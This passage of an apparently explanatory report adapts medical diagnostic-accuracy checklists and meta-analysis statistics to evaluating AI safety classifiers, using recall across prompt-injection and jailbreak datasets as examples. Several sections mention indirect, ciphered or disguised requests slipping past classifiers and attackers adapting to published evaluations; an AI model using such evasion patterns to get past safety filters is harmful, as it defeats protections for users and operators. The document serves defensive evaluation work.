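| 21b | What other conditions the remaining patients had | How many harmless prompts looked harmful |
| 23 | Counts of test results against the reference standard | The four counts in the two-by-two table |

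Readers can use the selection items to spot studies that left out difficult cases. Cohen and colleagues give the example of beta blockers, which slow the heart and interfere with the exercise test. Excluding patients who take them makes the test look more accurate than it will be in practice. A safety benchmark that drops very long prompts has the same flaw. Item 7 covers whether researchers found their patients through an earlier test, which also matters for safety data. Abdelnasser and colleagues, for instance, chose many of their Arabic replies because a classifier had already flagged them.

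Item 12 discourages researchers from trying many thresholds and publishing the best one. Cohen and colleagues warn that this makes a test look too good, especially in small studies, and that later studies may fail to reproduce the result. In their example of good practice, researchers studying a stool test for bowel cancer used a threshold of 50 nanograms per millilitre because they expected the Dutch screening programme to use it. Safety evaluators could likewise test a classifier at the threshold its operator plans to use. The best threshold varied between datasets in Fomin's tests, and choosing a new one for each test set would hide that kind of variation.

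For some medical tests, as much as 40% of results are unclear. One study of appendicitis scans counted every unclear result as an error, which gives a worst-case estimate. How unclear results are counted can also change how safety classifiers rank, as it did with Qwen Guard's "controversial" label. Reporting recall with that label counted first as unsafe and then as safe would add one line to a table.

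Items 21a and 21b deal with the spectrum effect. Almost any classifier can recognise a blunt request, just as almost any test can detect an advanced disease. Indirect requests are much harder to catch, as Karne's experiment showed. If a tester reports only the number of harmful requests, readers cannot tell whether the recall describes blunt or indirect ones.

The false-positive rate depends just as much on the mix of harmless prompts. Cohen and colleagues note that a medical test usually gives fewer false positives when the people without the disease are healthier. In safety benchmarks, Dolly's everyday instructions are like healthy volunteers, and a question about killing a Python process is like a patient whose chest pain has a harmless cause. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of everyday prompts and 40% of harmless prompts that look harmful. Its pooled false-positive rate is 1.4% if the harmful-looking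 prompts make up 1% of the harmless set, and 8.8% if they make up 20%.

The counts in item 23 let readers check the results and adapt them to another setting. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a study in which researchers asked patients with suspected appendicitis whether driving over speed bumps had hurt. It had hurt 33 of the 34 patients with appendicitis and 21 of the 30 without. Recall was 97%, the false-positive rate 70% and precision 61%. If only 10% of patients had appendicitis, and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, precision would be 13%. Cohen and colleagues prefer counts to percentages partly because researchers often miscalculate recall and specificity.

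STARD does not require anyone to analyse subgroups. Item 17 covers "any" analyses of variability, so a team that did none has nothing to report. Items 21a and 21b require a study to report the mix of patients but not the test's accuracy on each kind, and one two-by-two table for the whole study satisfies item 23. A study, or a safety evaluation that adopted the list unchanged, can therefore comply with every item and give only a single pooled recall. A separate two-by-two table for each subgroup would let readers calculate the pooled score, the macro average or the result for any other mix of subgroups.

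### What STARD-AI adds

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extended STARD to medical tests that use AI. Its checklist has 40 items, and several of the new ones cover the data, such as where it came from, who labelled it and how experienced the labellers were. For a safety classifier, reporting who labelled the data would tell readers whether the reference labels came from people or, as in *TRACE*, from a vote of language models.

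Three other items are more relevant to uneven performance. Under item 28, researchers state whether their data has the distribution of the disease they would expect among the people the test is meant for. For a safety benchmark in which 55% of the examples are harmful, the answer would have to be no, since harmful prompts are rare in ordinary traffic. That answer would still satisfy the item, which requires only disclosure.

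Under item 29, researchers who test on outside data should report how it differs from the data used in development. This would help readers interpret tests on held-out datasets. For example, they would know that AdvBench is a weak test for a classifier trained on HarmBench.

Item 23 covers error analysis and assessments of bias and fairness. For a safety classifier, an error analysis could mean reading the missed attacks to find what they have in common, and a fairness assessment could compare false-positive rates between languages. But the item ends with "if undertaken", so it is as optional as the analyses of variability. In one completed checklist, for a study of a test that uses sound recordings, the researchers gave a location in their paper for most items but left this one blank.

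### Where the medical analogy fails

A hospital that knows a test's recall at each level of severity can use its own mix of patients to forecast how many cases the test will miss. An operator cannot forecast missed attacks this way, because attackers can read published evaluations and deliberately adapt to the classifier. Some germs also evolve until a test no longer detects them, but they do not do so deliberately.

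Low recall on difficult cases is often more serious for a safety classifier than for a medical test, because the cases a medical test misses tend to be milder. Three diseased arteries are generally more dangerous than one, and also easier to detect. With the mix of 52, 64 and 53 heart patients, those with only one diseased artery would be 45% of the cases that the exercise test missed, although they make up 31% of the total. Disguising a request for nerve gas, by contrast, does not make the answer any less dangerous.

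Patients also come from a population that researchers can define. A study can enrol everyone who arrives at a particular hospital with chest pain during one year, and the next year's patients will probably be similar. An operator can similarly take a random sample of harmless prompts from live traffic, but cannot sample attacks this way because some of the most important ones do not exist yet.

In both medicine and safety evaluation, people have to define the condition being tested for. Whether a prompt is harmful depends on a policy that someone wrote, and two companies can disagree. Diabetes and high blood pressure are defined by cut-offs that experts chose. Researchers who follow STARD report those cut-offs and the reasons for them, and safety evaluators can also publish the policy behind their reference labels.

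The items on thresholds, harmless look-alikes and two-by-two tables still apply almost unchanged, because they do not depend on how attackers behave. The items on selection and the intended population still make sense only for harmless prompts. For attack prompts, testers could instead report who wrote them, when, and whether the writers could try them on the classifier while writing them. The distribution of severity loses most of its value as a forecast, because attackers choose how much to disguise a request. Recall at each level of disguise is more useful than the number of test prompts at that level.

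Item 17 becomes more important in safety tests, but its distinction between planned and exploratory analyses needs some adjustment. Cohen and colleagues warn that subgroup differences found after looking at the data often fail to appear in later studies. A doctor who notices that a test did badly in patients born in March has probably found a coincidence, and checking would mean recruiting more patients. A tester who notices that a classifier misses ciphered requests can write 200 new ones and check the same afternoon. Unplanned findings are therefore worth pursuing in safety tests, as long as the tester confirms them on new prompts and reports that they were unplanned.

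AI testers can also write the same request in several ways and give every version to every classifier, as Karne did with indirect, direct and blunt wordings. Doctors can't give a patient a mild and a severe form of the same disease to see which one a test detects, so they have to compare different patients, who may also differ in age, sex or other illnesses. With matched prompts, a difference in recall comes from the wording or from chance.

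### Whether the checklists improved reporting

Reporting appears to have improved modestly after the STARD checklist came out in 2003. Bossuyt and colleagues report that studies published afterward covered an average of 1.4 more of its 25 items than earlier studies did (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.2). Comparing earlier and later studies cannot separate the checklist's effect from a general improvement in research standards. Journals that adopted STARD also tend to publish more complete reports, but they may already have had stricter editors.

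Reports on medical AI had large gaps. *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts* (McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor, 2022) checked 51 abstracts from two 2019 conferences against the 11-item STARD checklist for abstracts. The average abstract covered 5.8 items. Only eight gave an accuracy estimate with a measure of its uncertainty, and only nine adequately described which patients were eligible and where the data came from. The abstracts used 30 performance measures, and the most common, overall accuracy, appeared in 30 abstracts. To the researchers' knowledge, neither conference had adopted the checklist, so these results show how authors report without one. The abstracts also predate STARD-AI by six years.

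Optional subgroup analyses remained rare. Murad and colleagues examined 92 systematic reviews published between 2003 and 2020. Fourteen discussed the spectrum effect as a possible influence on accuracy, and seven analysed subgroups by prevalence, although all 92 contained the counts needed to calculate prevalence. STARD does not cover systematic reviews, but the reviewers specialised in judging diagnostic tests and had decades of warnings to draw on.

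Because reporting improved only slightly after 2003, Bossuyt and colleagues concluded that a checklist is not enough. They proposed adding writing aids for authors and tools for reviewers and editors, and suggested that funders and research institutions could make STARD mandatory.

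## Measuring how uneven a classifier is

A separate two-by-two table for every subgroup can run to several pages, so readers often want one number for how much a classifier's performance varies across them. Medicine has several such measures, which statisticians developed for meta-analysis, where researchers combine the results of many studies of the same treatment or test. The results always differ somewhat because each study includes only a sample of patients. Heterogeneity is the variation beyond this sampling error. Safety testers can use the same measures by treating each dataset as a study.

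### Six datasets and one pooled recall

Six datasets in Fomin's benchmark contain only attacks, so the share of prompts flagged in each is the recall on that dataset. Each figure comes from a probe trained without that dataset. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Dataset | Prompts | Recall | Log-odds (y) | Sampling variance (v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | 98.9% | 4.46 | 0.0843 |
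| AdvBench | 520 | 90.8% | 2.29 | 0.0230 |
| Mosscap | 10,114 | 79.4% | 1.35 | 0.0006 |
| LLMail | 9,998 | 71.4% | 0.92 | 0.0005 |
| Yanismiraoui | 1,034 | 55.8% | 0.23 | 0.0039 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 42.8% | −0.29 | 0.0102 |

The probes caught about 17,432 of the 23,120 attacks, for a pooled recall of 75.4%. The usual 95% margin of error for a share R of N items is 1.96 × √(R × (1 − R) / N), which is about 0.6 points here. But recall on each of the six datasets differs from 75.4% by about four points or more. The margin measures uncertainty about recall on this particular mixture, 87% of which comes from Mosscap and LLMail, so an operator can learn almost nothing from it about recall on a seventh dataset.

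### Q, I² and τ²

The measures of heterogeneity work better with log-odds, y = ln(r / (1 − r)), than with recall r. A recall of 50% has log-odds of 0, and one of 90% has log-odds of 2.2. Recall must lie between 0% and 100%, but log-odds have no limits, so a bell curve is a more plausible model for them. The sampling variance v of the log-odds is approximately 1/caught + 1/missed.

Cochran's Q adds up the squared distances from the mean, giving precise results more weight:

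Q = Σ (y_i − ȳ)² / v_i

Here ȳ is the mean of the log-odds, weighted by 1/v_i. If all k datasets had the same true recall, Q would be about k − 1, which is 5 here, and would exceed 11.1 only one time in twenty. Q is actually 737, so chance cannot explain the differences between the six recalls.

I² converts Q into a percentage:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

If the result is negative, it counts as zero. I² estimates the share of the variation between the measured results that reflects true differences rather than sampling error. For the six datasets it is 732/737, or 99.3%.

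The third measure, τ², is the variance of the true log-odds between datasets, and its square root τ is their standard deviation. Statisticians have many ways to estimate it. Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues (2015), in *Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis*, reviewed 16. The most common one, which many programs use by default, is the DerSimonian–Laird estimator:

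τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw² / Σw), with w = 1/v

This gives 0.30 for the six datasets. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which finds the τ² that best fits the spread of the results, gives 2.83. The estimates differ so much because DerSimonian–Laird weights each dataset by its precision. Mosscap and LLMail have 90% of the total weight, and their recalls are close together. InjecAgent, the most extreme dataset, has 0.3% of the weight.

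Veroniki and colleagues report that the DerSimonian–Laird estimate can be far too low when the true variance is large, and that the method is inefficient when studies differ in size. Both conditions apply here. Veroniki and colleagues prefer the Paule–Mandel method, or REML for continuous outcomes. Paule–Mandel gives 2.86 for the six datasets, so the choice between those two hardly matters. *Evaluating the properties of the fragility index of meta-analyses* (2025) also recommends REML, but notes that its algorithm sometimes fails to find an answer.

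With the REML estimate, τ is 1.68 and the centre of the distribution is 1.48, which corresponds to a recall of 81%. The range within one standard deviation of the centre corresponds to recalls from 45% to 96%. But six datasets are too few to estimate τ² well. The Q-profile method, which Veroniki and colleagues recommend, gives a 95% confidence interval for τ² of about 1.1 to 17.

### Why I² misleads

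Suppose one classifier is tested on three large datasets and another on three tiny ones:

| Prompts per dataset | Recalls | Q | I² | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88%, 90%, 92% | 88.9 | 98% | 2.0 points |
| 20 | 80%, 90%, 100% | 4.4 | 55% | 7.4 points |

The first classifier is very consistent, and few operators would care about a difference of two points. Its I² is still close to 100%, because with 10,000 prompts per dataset almost none of the variation is sampling error. The second classifier may be much less consistent, with an estimated τ nearly four times as large, but its I² is lower because so much of the variation could be sampling error.

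These figures use plain percentages and the variance of the pooled recall because a recall of 100% has infinite log-odds. A common workaround is to add 0.5 to the numbers of caught and missed prompts before calculating the log-odds. This lowers I² from 55% to 27% in the small example but leaves it at 98% in the large one, so I² depends heavily on the method when datasets are small.

Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, demonstrated the problem with 70 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. They simulated larger versions of the same trials without changing the true variation between them. When the trials were 64 times as large, I² rose from 19% to 96%, while the estimates of τ² only fluctuated between 0.008 and 0.028. In a separate set of 99 meta-analyses, I² was also higher when the studies were larger, even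 after the researchers adjusted for τ.

The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to medical reviews, describes an I² of 75% to 100% as "considerable heterogeneity". That label would apply to both the classifier whose recalls range from 88% to 92% and Fomin's probes, whose recalls range from 43% to 99%. The handbook's ranges also overlap, so an I² of 55% counts as both "moderate" and "substantial". According to *Interpreting Heterogeneity Beyond I2 in Meta‐Analysis* (2026), the developers of I² never intended such ranges as decision rules.

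A low I² does not prove consistency either. *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* (2015) warns that Q is not very informative with few studies. In the example with 20 prompts per dataset, Q is too low to rule out chance, but true recall could easily differ by 20 points between datasets.

### The prediction interval

A prediction interval is the range in which performance on a new dataset of the same kind is expected to fall. Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta‐analysis*, give the conventional formula:

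centre ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the centre, and t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. For the six datasets, the interval is 1.48 ± 2.78 × √(2.83 + 0.47), or −3.57 to 6.52 in log-odds. Converted back into recall, that is about 3% to 99.9%. (With plain percentages instead of log-odds, the upper limit would be above 130%.)

The same results give a pooled recall of 75.4% with a margin of 0.6 points, and a prediction interval that covers almost every possible recall. Both are correct, but they measure different kinds of uncertainty. Adding more prompts from Mosscap and LLMail would narrow the margin further but barely change the prediction interval.

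The exact limits depend on choices that a tester should report:

| Calculation | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|
| REML, k − 2 degrees of freedom | 3% to 99.9% |
| REML, k − 1 degrees of freedom | 4% to 99.8% |
| REML, normal distribution instead of t | 11% to 99.4% |
| DerSimonian–Laird, k − 2 degrees of freedom | 43% to 95% |
| REML, k − 2 degrees of freedom, without InjecAgent | 7% to 99% |

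The DerSimonian–Laird interval looks much more useful, but the results for two of the six datasets used to calculate it, HarmBench and InjecAgent, fall outside it. A tester using a program's default settings could easily publish this interval without noticing the problem.

The six datasets are not a random sample of attack datasets, although all these intervals are calculated as if they were. Fomin chose them from what was publicly available, and nobody can list the population they came from. If the next dataset contains a new kind of attack, recall on it could fall outside any of these ranges. Attacks chosen by someone looking for a weakness are even less like a random sample.

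The method also assumes that the true log-odds follow a bell curve, and six points are too few to check this. Leaving out InjecAgent lowers τ² from 2.83 to about 1, because log-odds stretch out the differences near 100%. Because each dataset had its own probe, the interval describes how well a training method carries over to new data, not how one classifier performs. To assess a finished classifier, the tester would need results from one fixed model at one threshold.

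Even when the assumptions hold, a single prediction interval can be far off. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of meta-analyses in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*. With five studies and high heterogeneity, the intervals from one method covered close to the nominal 95% of true effects on average, but few individual intervals were close to that figure. About 60% of them covered more than 99% of the true effects, while a few covered only 20% to 60%.

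Partlett and Riley found that the conventional formula works best when heterogeneity is large and studies are similar in size. With ten studies of equal size, its intervals contained the new effect 94.6% of the time when the variance between studies was ten times the sampling variance, but only 88.3% of the time when the two variances were equal. The very unequal sizes of Fomin's datasets should matter little for the REML interval, because even the largest sampling variance (0.084) is far smaller than τ² (2.83).

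### When recall and false alarms move together

Recall can vary between datasets even if a classifier is equally good at telling harmful from harmless prompts in all of them. Suppose harmful prompts have scores that follow a bell curve around 2, harmless prompts have scores around 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Three teams test the classifier at different thresholds:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate |
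|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 7% |

The AUROC is 0.92 in all three tests. With 1,000 harmful prompts in each, I² for recall would be 99%. A reader who saw only the recalls might conclude that the classifier fails on the third dataset.

Medical researchers call this the threshold effect. Naaktgeboren, Ochodo and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing variability in results in systematic reviews of diagnostic studies*, note that thresholds can also differ implicitly, for example when two doctors read the same scan differently. A safety classifier's threshold can differ implicitly too. Its operator may use 0.5 everywhere, but if formal language lowers every score by the same amount, this has the same effect as raising the threshold for formal text.

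PolyGuard's results in *BABELSAFE* look like such a case, because its recall and its false-positive rate both fell on the queries reworded in an official tone. The diagnostic odds ratio combines the two rates by dividing the odds that the classifier flags a harmful item by the odds that it flags a harmless one. PolyGuard's ratio was about 7 on the plain queries and 13 on the reworded ones, so by this measure it separated harmful from harmless queries at least as well after the rewording.

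The lost recall still matters to an operator who keeps the same threshold. Naaktgeboren and colleagues warn against relying on the odds ratio alone because opposite changes in recall and specificity can cancel out in it, even though a miss and a false alarm rarely have the same consequences.

The bivariate model keeps the two rates apart and estimates how they vary together. It treats each dataset as one pair drawn from a two-dimensional bell curve:

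(log-odds of recall, log-odds of specificity) ~ Normal(means μ₁ and μ₂, variances τ₁² and τ₂², correlation ρ)

The model also allows for sampling error in both rates. When thresholds differ, ρ is usually negative, because datasets with higher recall tend to have lower specificity. The variance of recall among datasets with the same specificity is τ₁² × (1 − ρ²). If ρ is −0.8, only 36% of the variance in recall remains at a fixed specificity, and much of the apparent unevenness might disappear if the operator could set a suitable threshold for each kind of text. If ρ is near zero, differences in threshold probably explain little of the unevenness.

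The prediction interval becomes a region, usually an ellipse when drawn in log-odds. *A case study of an individual participant data meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy* (López Malo Vázquez de Lara, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) drew such regions for a depression questionnaire tested in 58 studies with 17,436 people. It fitted the model four times, adding studies in order of date. The standard errors of the average rates shrank each time, but the variation between studies did not shrink steadily. Adding studies improved the estimate of the average but did not make the questionnaire more consistent across groups of people.

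### Datasets with only one label

The bivariate model requires both recall and specificity from each dataset. Eleven of the 17 datasets that Fomin held out have only one label, so they cannot provide both.

A tester could pair the harmful prompts in HarmBench with the harmless ones in Enron, or just as well with those in Dolly. The six harmful and five harmless datasets allow 30 such pairs, and the estimated correlation would depend on which pairs the tester picked. The correlation would not measure whether the same kind of text lowers both rates.

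The other six datasets contain both labels, but Fomin reports only the accuracy for each, which does not determine recall and specificity. Half of Jayavibhav's prompts are harmful, so the 69.1% accuracy on that dataset could mean a recall of 100% and a specificity of 38%, or the reverse. Even with the missing figures, six pairs would be very little data for fitting a model with two means, two variances and a correlation.

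A tester can still calculate separate intervals for the two rates. For the five all-harmless datasets, the same method gives a prediction interval for the false-positive rate from almost zero to nearly 90%. However, separate intervals don't show whether high recall and a low false-positive rate are likely to occur together. Benchmark builders could solve this by adding harmless prompts of the same form to each attack dataset, such as ordinary emails to LLMail or harmless tool results to InjecAgent.

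### What medical reviewers actually report

Medical reviewers have had these tools for years but often use the less informative ones. Naaktgeboren and colleagues examined 53 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests published in 2012:

| Measure | Meta-analyses that used it |
|---|---|
| I² | 31 (58%) |
| Cochran's Q | 28 (53%) |
| τ² | 7 (13%) |
| Prediction interval or region | 3 (6%) |

Eighteen of the 53 used a bivariate model or the closely related hierarchical ROC model, which fits a curve through the pairs. Both models estimate the variation between studies, but only one of the 18 reported τ², and only two drew prediction regions. Only 15 of the 53 abstracts mentioned variability.

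Statistical models had improved more than reporting by the time of a larger survey, *Heterogeneity in Systematic Reviews of Medical Imaging Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies* (White, Phua and colleagues, 2024), which examined 242 reviews of medical scans. Sixty percent used a bivariate model, but 76% relied on I² to assess heterogeneity, including 122 of the reviews with a bivariate model. White and colleagues call that combination inappropriate because I² is calculated for one rate at a time and ignores the threshold effect. Only a third considered threshold effects. Most reviews described their heterogeneity as moderate or high, usually without explaining the basis for that description.

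They recommend prediction regions when a review has at least ten studies. They also advise readers to focus more on how close the results lie to the summary ROC curve, which traces the tradeoff between recall and false positives, than on how far apart the results are. Results spread out along the curve suggest different thresholds, while results far from it suggest real differences in accuracy.

*Investigations of Heterogeneity in Diagnostic Test Accuracy Meta-Analysis* (Mischinger, Ernst and colleagues, 2026), the newest survey, covers 100 diagnostic meta-analyses from 2024, about a quarter of them on AI-based tests. Of these, 61 looked for causes of heterogeneity, typically with about six studies per subgroup. Seventeen of the 61 didn't describe their analysis clearly enough to identify the statistical model. Of the other 44, 14 analysed recall and specificity separately in at least some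 subgroups. Reviews that found a significant difference between subgroups had tested a median of 5 possible causes, compared with 1.5 in those that found none, though both had similar numbers of studies. Some of the differences may therefore be false positives from repeated testing.

I² probably remains in use because it always lies between 0% and 100% and readers can interpret it without knowing anything about log-odds. Researchers have since proposed other measures that are nearly as easy to read.

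Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, suggest reporting the share of comparable studies whose true result should fall above or below some meaningful limit. In their example, exercise programmes for people with heart failure improved quality of life by an average of 7.4 points, with a prediction interval from a 20-point improvement to a 5-point decline. They estimated that there would be a meaningful benefit in 65% of comparable studies and a meaningful harm in 3%.

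For Fomin's six datasets, the same calculation with the REML estimate implies that recall would be below 50% on about 23% of comparable datasets and above 90% on about 35%. These figures are easier for an operator to use than an interval from 3% to 99.9%, but they depend on the same assumptions. Siemens and colleagues warn that such estimates can be imprecise when there are few studies.

Another option is the median odds ratio, exp(0.954 × τ). For two datasets chosen at random, it is the median factor by which the odds of catching an attack are higher in the easier dataset than in the harder one. It is about 5 for Fomin's datasets and 1.2 for the example with recalls of 88% to 92%, although I² is nearly the same for both.

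*From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a percentage measure that, unlike I², does not depend on study size. This measure applies only to continuous outcomes such as blood pressure, so a tester could not use it for recall.

### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Could chance alone explain the differences? | Q |
| How much of the measured variation is real? | I² |
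| How much does true recall vary between datasets? | τ or the median odds ratio, with a confidence interval |
| What recall should we expect on a new dataset of the same kind? | Prediction interval |
| How often would recall fall below a required minimum? | Expected share of comparable datasets |
| Do recall and the false-positive rate vary together? | Bivariate model |

When a safety benchmark has thousands of prompts per dataset, Q is nearly always statistically significant and I² is nearly always close to 100%, so they add little. The prediction interval is the most useful of these measures for an operator about to use a classifier on new material, provided the tester has enough datasets. With only a handful, it is mainly useful as a warning that the pooled margin of error is far too narrow.

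None of these measures shows which dataset the classifier fails on. Swapping the recalls on AdvBench and HarmBench would hardly change the REML estimate of τ² or the prediction interval. The same would be true if the probes caught 42.8% of the attacks on AI agents in InjecAgent and 98.9% of the plain requests in HarmBench. That weakness on agent attacks would matter a great deal to a company whose agents read web pages and emails, and only the recall for each dataset would reveal it.

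## How many test items a subgroup needs, and who chooses the subgroups

Reporting recall for every subgroup creates two problems that a pooled score over thousands of prompts largely avoids. Recall based on 20 prompts is a rough estimate, and a tester who looks at many such estimates will find some that look alarming by chance. Developers can also quote only the subgroups where their classifier did well.

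### Error bars for one subgroup

Suppose a classifier catches 18 of 20 ciphered requests. Its recall on those 20 is exactly 90%, but an operator wants to know how well it will do on other ciphered requests. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. According to *New Report*, a summary of this work by NIST, the US standards agency, some pairs of chatbots may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Calculating error bars for generalized accuracy means treating the 20 requests as a random sample of ciphered requests.

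The textbook margin of error gives 77% to 103% for 18 out of 20. If the classifier caught all 20, the margin would be zero. The Wilson interval, which *CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning benchmark, uses for its error bars, avoids both absurdities:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √((p × (1 − p) + z²/4n) / n)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured recall, n is the number of harmful items, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the classifier catches 18 of 20 harmful items, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%.

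Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from resampling the data were also too narrow. The Wilson interval contained the true accuracy about as often as intended, as did a simple Bayesian interval, the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + caught, 1 + missed) distribution.

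If a classifier misses nothing in n items, its true miss rate m could still be well above zero. The chance of no misses is (1 − m)^n, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/n.

| Harmful items | 95% interval if the classifier catches 90% | Possible miss rate if it misses none |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% to 97% | 15% |
| 50 | 79% to 96% | 6% |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | 3% |
| 200 | 85% to 93% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 0.3% |

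A small subgroup can reveal a large failure, but it cannot show that a classifier is reliable. If the classifier caught only 8 of the 20 ciphered requests, the interval for its catch rate would be 22% to 61%, and even at the upper limit it would still miss more than a third of such requests. In the Arabic test by Abdelnasser and colleagues, Qwen3Guard caught more than 80% of the harmful replies in each of the 12 categories, but in four of them the lower limit of the interval was between 67% and 73%.

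The number of items a tester needs depends on the claim being tested. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) treats whether a model meets a required standard as a hypothesis test. If the requirement is a recall above 80%, then by the usual approximation, a tester who wants an 80% chance of demonstrating it at the 5% significance level needs about 80 harmful items when the true recall is 90%, and about 370 when it is 85%.

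### Variants of the same request

These calculations assume that the items are independent. Testers often start with a few seed requests and rewrite each one many times, and a classifier that catches one version is more likely to catch the others. If each seed has m variants and the results for two variants of the same seed have a correlation of ρ, then N prompts carry about as much information as

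N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, this gives:

| Seeds | Variants per seed | Prompts | Equivalent independent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 95 |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 98 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At a recall of 90%, a tester who treated the 1,000 prompts in the first row as independent would report a margin of error of about two percentage points instead of six. Doubling the number of variants would add little information, while doubling the number of seeds and halving the variants would nearly double it.

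A tester can correct the error bars without knowing the correlation. The cluster-robust standard error adds up the deviations from the mean within each seed before squaring them, so errors that occur together count for more. Hong and colleagues extend this method to recall, F1 and other metrics computed from the two-by-two table. The method relies on many independent seeds. In Bowyer and colleagues' small simulated tests, cluster-robust intervals were still too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters was accurate at every size.

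Another option is to resample whole seed requests. Abdelnasser and colleagues had 49,620 prompts, made up of 8,270 requests in six varieties of Arabic, and they kept all six versions of a request together when they resampled to get error bars.

### False alarms among many subgroups

Suppose a test has 20 subgroups of 20 harmful prompts each, and the classifier's true recall is 90% in all of them. Each subgroup has a 4.3% chance of showing a recall of 75% or less, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9568^20 = 59%. On average, two or three subgroups would show a recall of 100%. A critic could therefore quote a low score and the developer a perfect one, even though the classifier is equally good in every subgroup.

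The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 subgroups, each is tested at the 0.25% level instead of 5%, so a subgroup's recall counts as significantly below 90% only if the classifier catches 13 or fewer of its 20 prompts. This prevents most false alarms but also hides real weaknesses. A subgroup with a true recall of 70% would go undetected 61% of the time.

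The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the subgroups it flags, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 5% × k/m, and flags the first k subgroups.

Abdelnasser and colleagues made 165 comparisons of how often three Arabic chatbots gave unsafe replies in Modern Standard Arabic and in five regional varieties, for 11 kinds of harm. In each comparison, they counted the requests whose result changed between the two varieties. If the variety makes no difference, each change is equally likely to go either way. Five changes in the same direction then have a p-value of 2 × 0.5^5 = 6.25%, so a comparison with fewer than six changes cannot be significant at the 5% level. They marked 24 such comparisons and did not interpret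 them. All 24 involved the two chatbots that gave fewer unsafe replies.

For one of those chatbots, Fanar 2, the rate of unsafe replies about child sexual exploitation rose from 4.7% to 9.4% in both Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic. The published figures imply that five replies became unsafe in each variety and none became safe. For such a serious harm, this is a good reason to write more prompts, though it doesn't prove a weakness.

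Rankings need the same caution. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing language models, also analyses a public leaderboard. After correction for multiple comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

The right threshold for flagging a subgroup depends on the consequences of a false alarm. If a false alarm only means testing another hundred prompts, a tester can tolerate many of them, whereas an overlooked weakness stays open to attackers. A loose threshold makes sense for deciding what to investigate, but announcing that a classifier has failed calls for a strict one.

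### Partial pooling

A hierarchical model offers a compromise between one pooled recall and a separate estimate for each subgroup. It assumes that the true recalls come from a common distribution and pulls each measured recall towards the mean, with small subgroups moving most. Statisticians call this partial pooling, or shrinkage. In the beta-binomial version, which *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) applies to benchmark tasks, the estimate for a subgroup with known values of M and K is

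(caught + K × M) / (n + K)

M is the mean recall across subgroups, and K is the number of imaginary items with that recall that the model adds to each one. K is large when the subgroups' true recalls are close together. If they have a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about four points, K is about 50:

| Caught | Measured recall | Estimate after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 86% |
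| 8 of 20 | 40% | 76% |
| 400 of 1,000 | 40% | 42% |

If the assumption about the spread is right, pooling reduces the typical error of a 20-item estimate from 6.6 points to 3.6. It also removes many of the false alarms, because a recall of 75% on 20 prompts is probably bad luck, and the model moves the estimate toward the overall average. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a hierarchical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that no separate correction for multiple comparisons is needed.

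In the second row, the model's 95% interval for the subgroup is about 65% to 85%, while the Wilson interval for the same 20 prompts is 22% to 61%. If the classifier catches only 40% of these requests, the model's estimate hides the failure much as a pooled score would. With a standard deviation of 13 points instead of 4, K would be about 4 and the estimate would be 48%.

A full hierarchical model estimates the spread between subgroups from the data, so a failing subgroup raises that estimate and weakens the pull towards the mean. But the result also depends on the prior, the tester's initial assumption about the spread. Luettgau and colleagues' first example uses a prior that puts 95% of its weight on a standard deviation below about 0.2 log-odds, or two percentage points at a recall of 90%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores were much further apart, at 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. With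 1,257 and 6,768 questions, the data easily outweighed the prior, but 20 prompts per subgroup would not. The standard deviation for Fomin's six attack datasets was 1.68 log-odds, more than eight times the 0.2 in that example. Luettgau and colleagues do recommend checking what results a prior implies before using it.

They also argue that ordinary error bars understate uncertainty because they are much narrower than the hierarchical model's intervals. But they compare standard errors, which cover about 68%, with 95% intervals. The ordinary 95% interval for the coding score is 44% to 50%, and the hierarchical model's is 44% to 49%. Partial pooling therefore made almost no difference in that example, as one would expect with so many questions.

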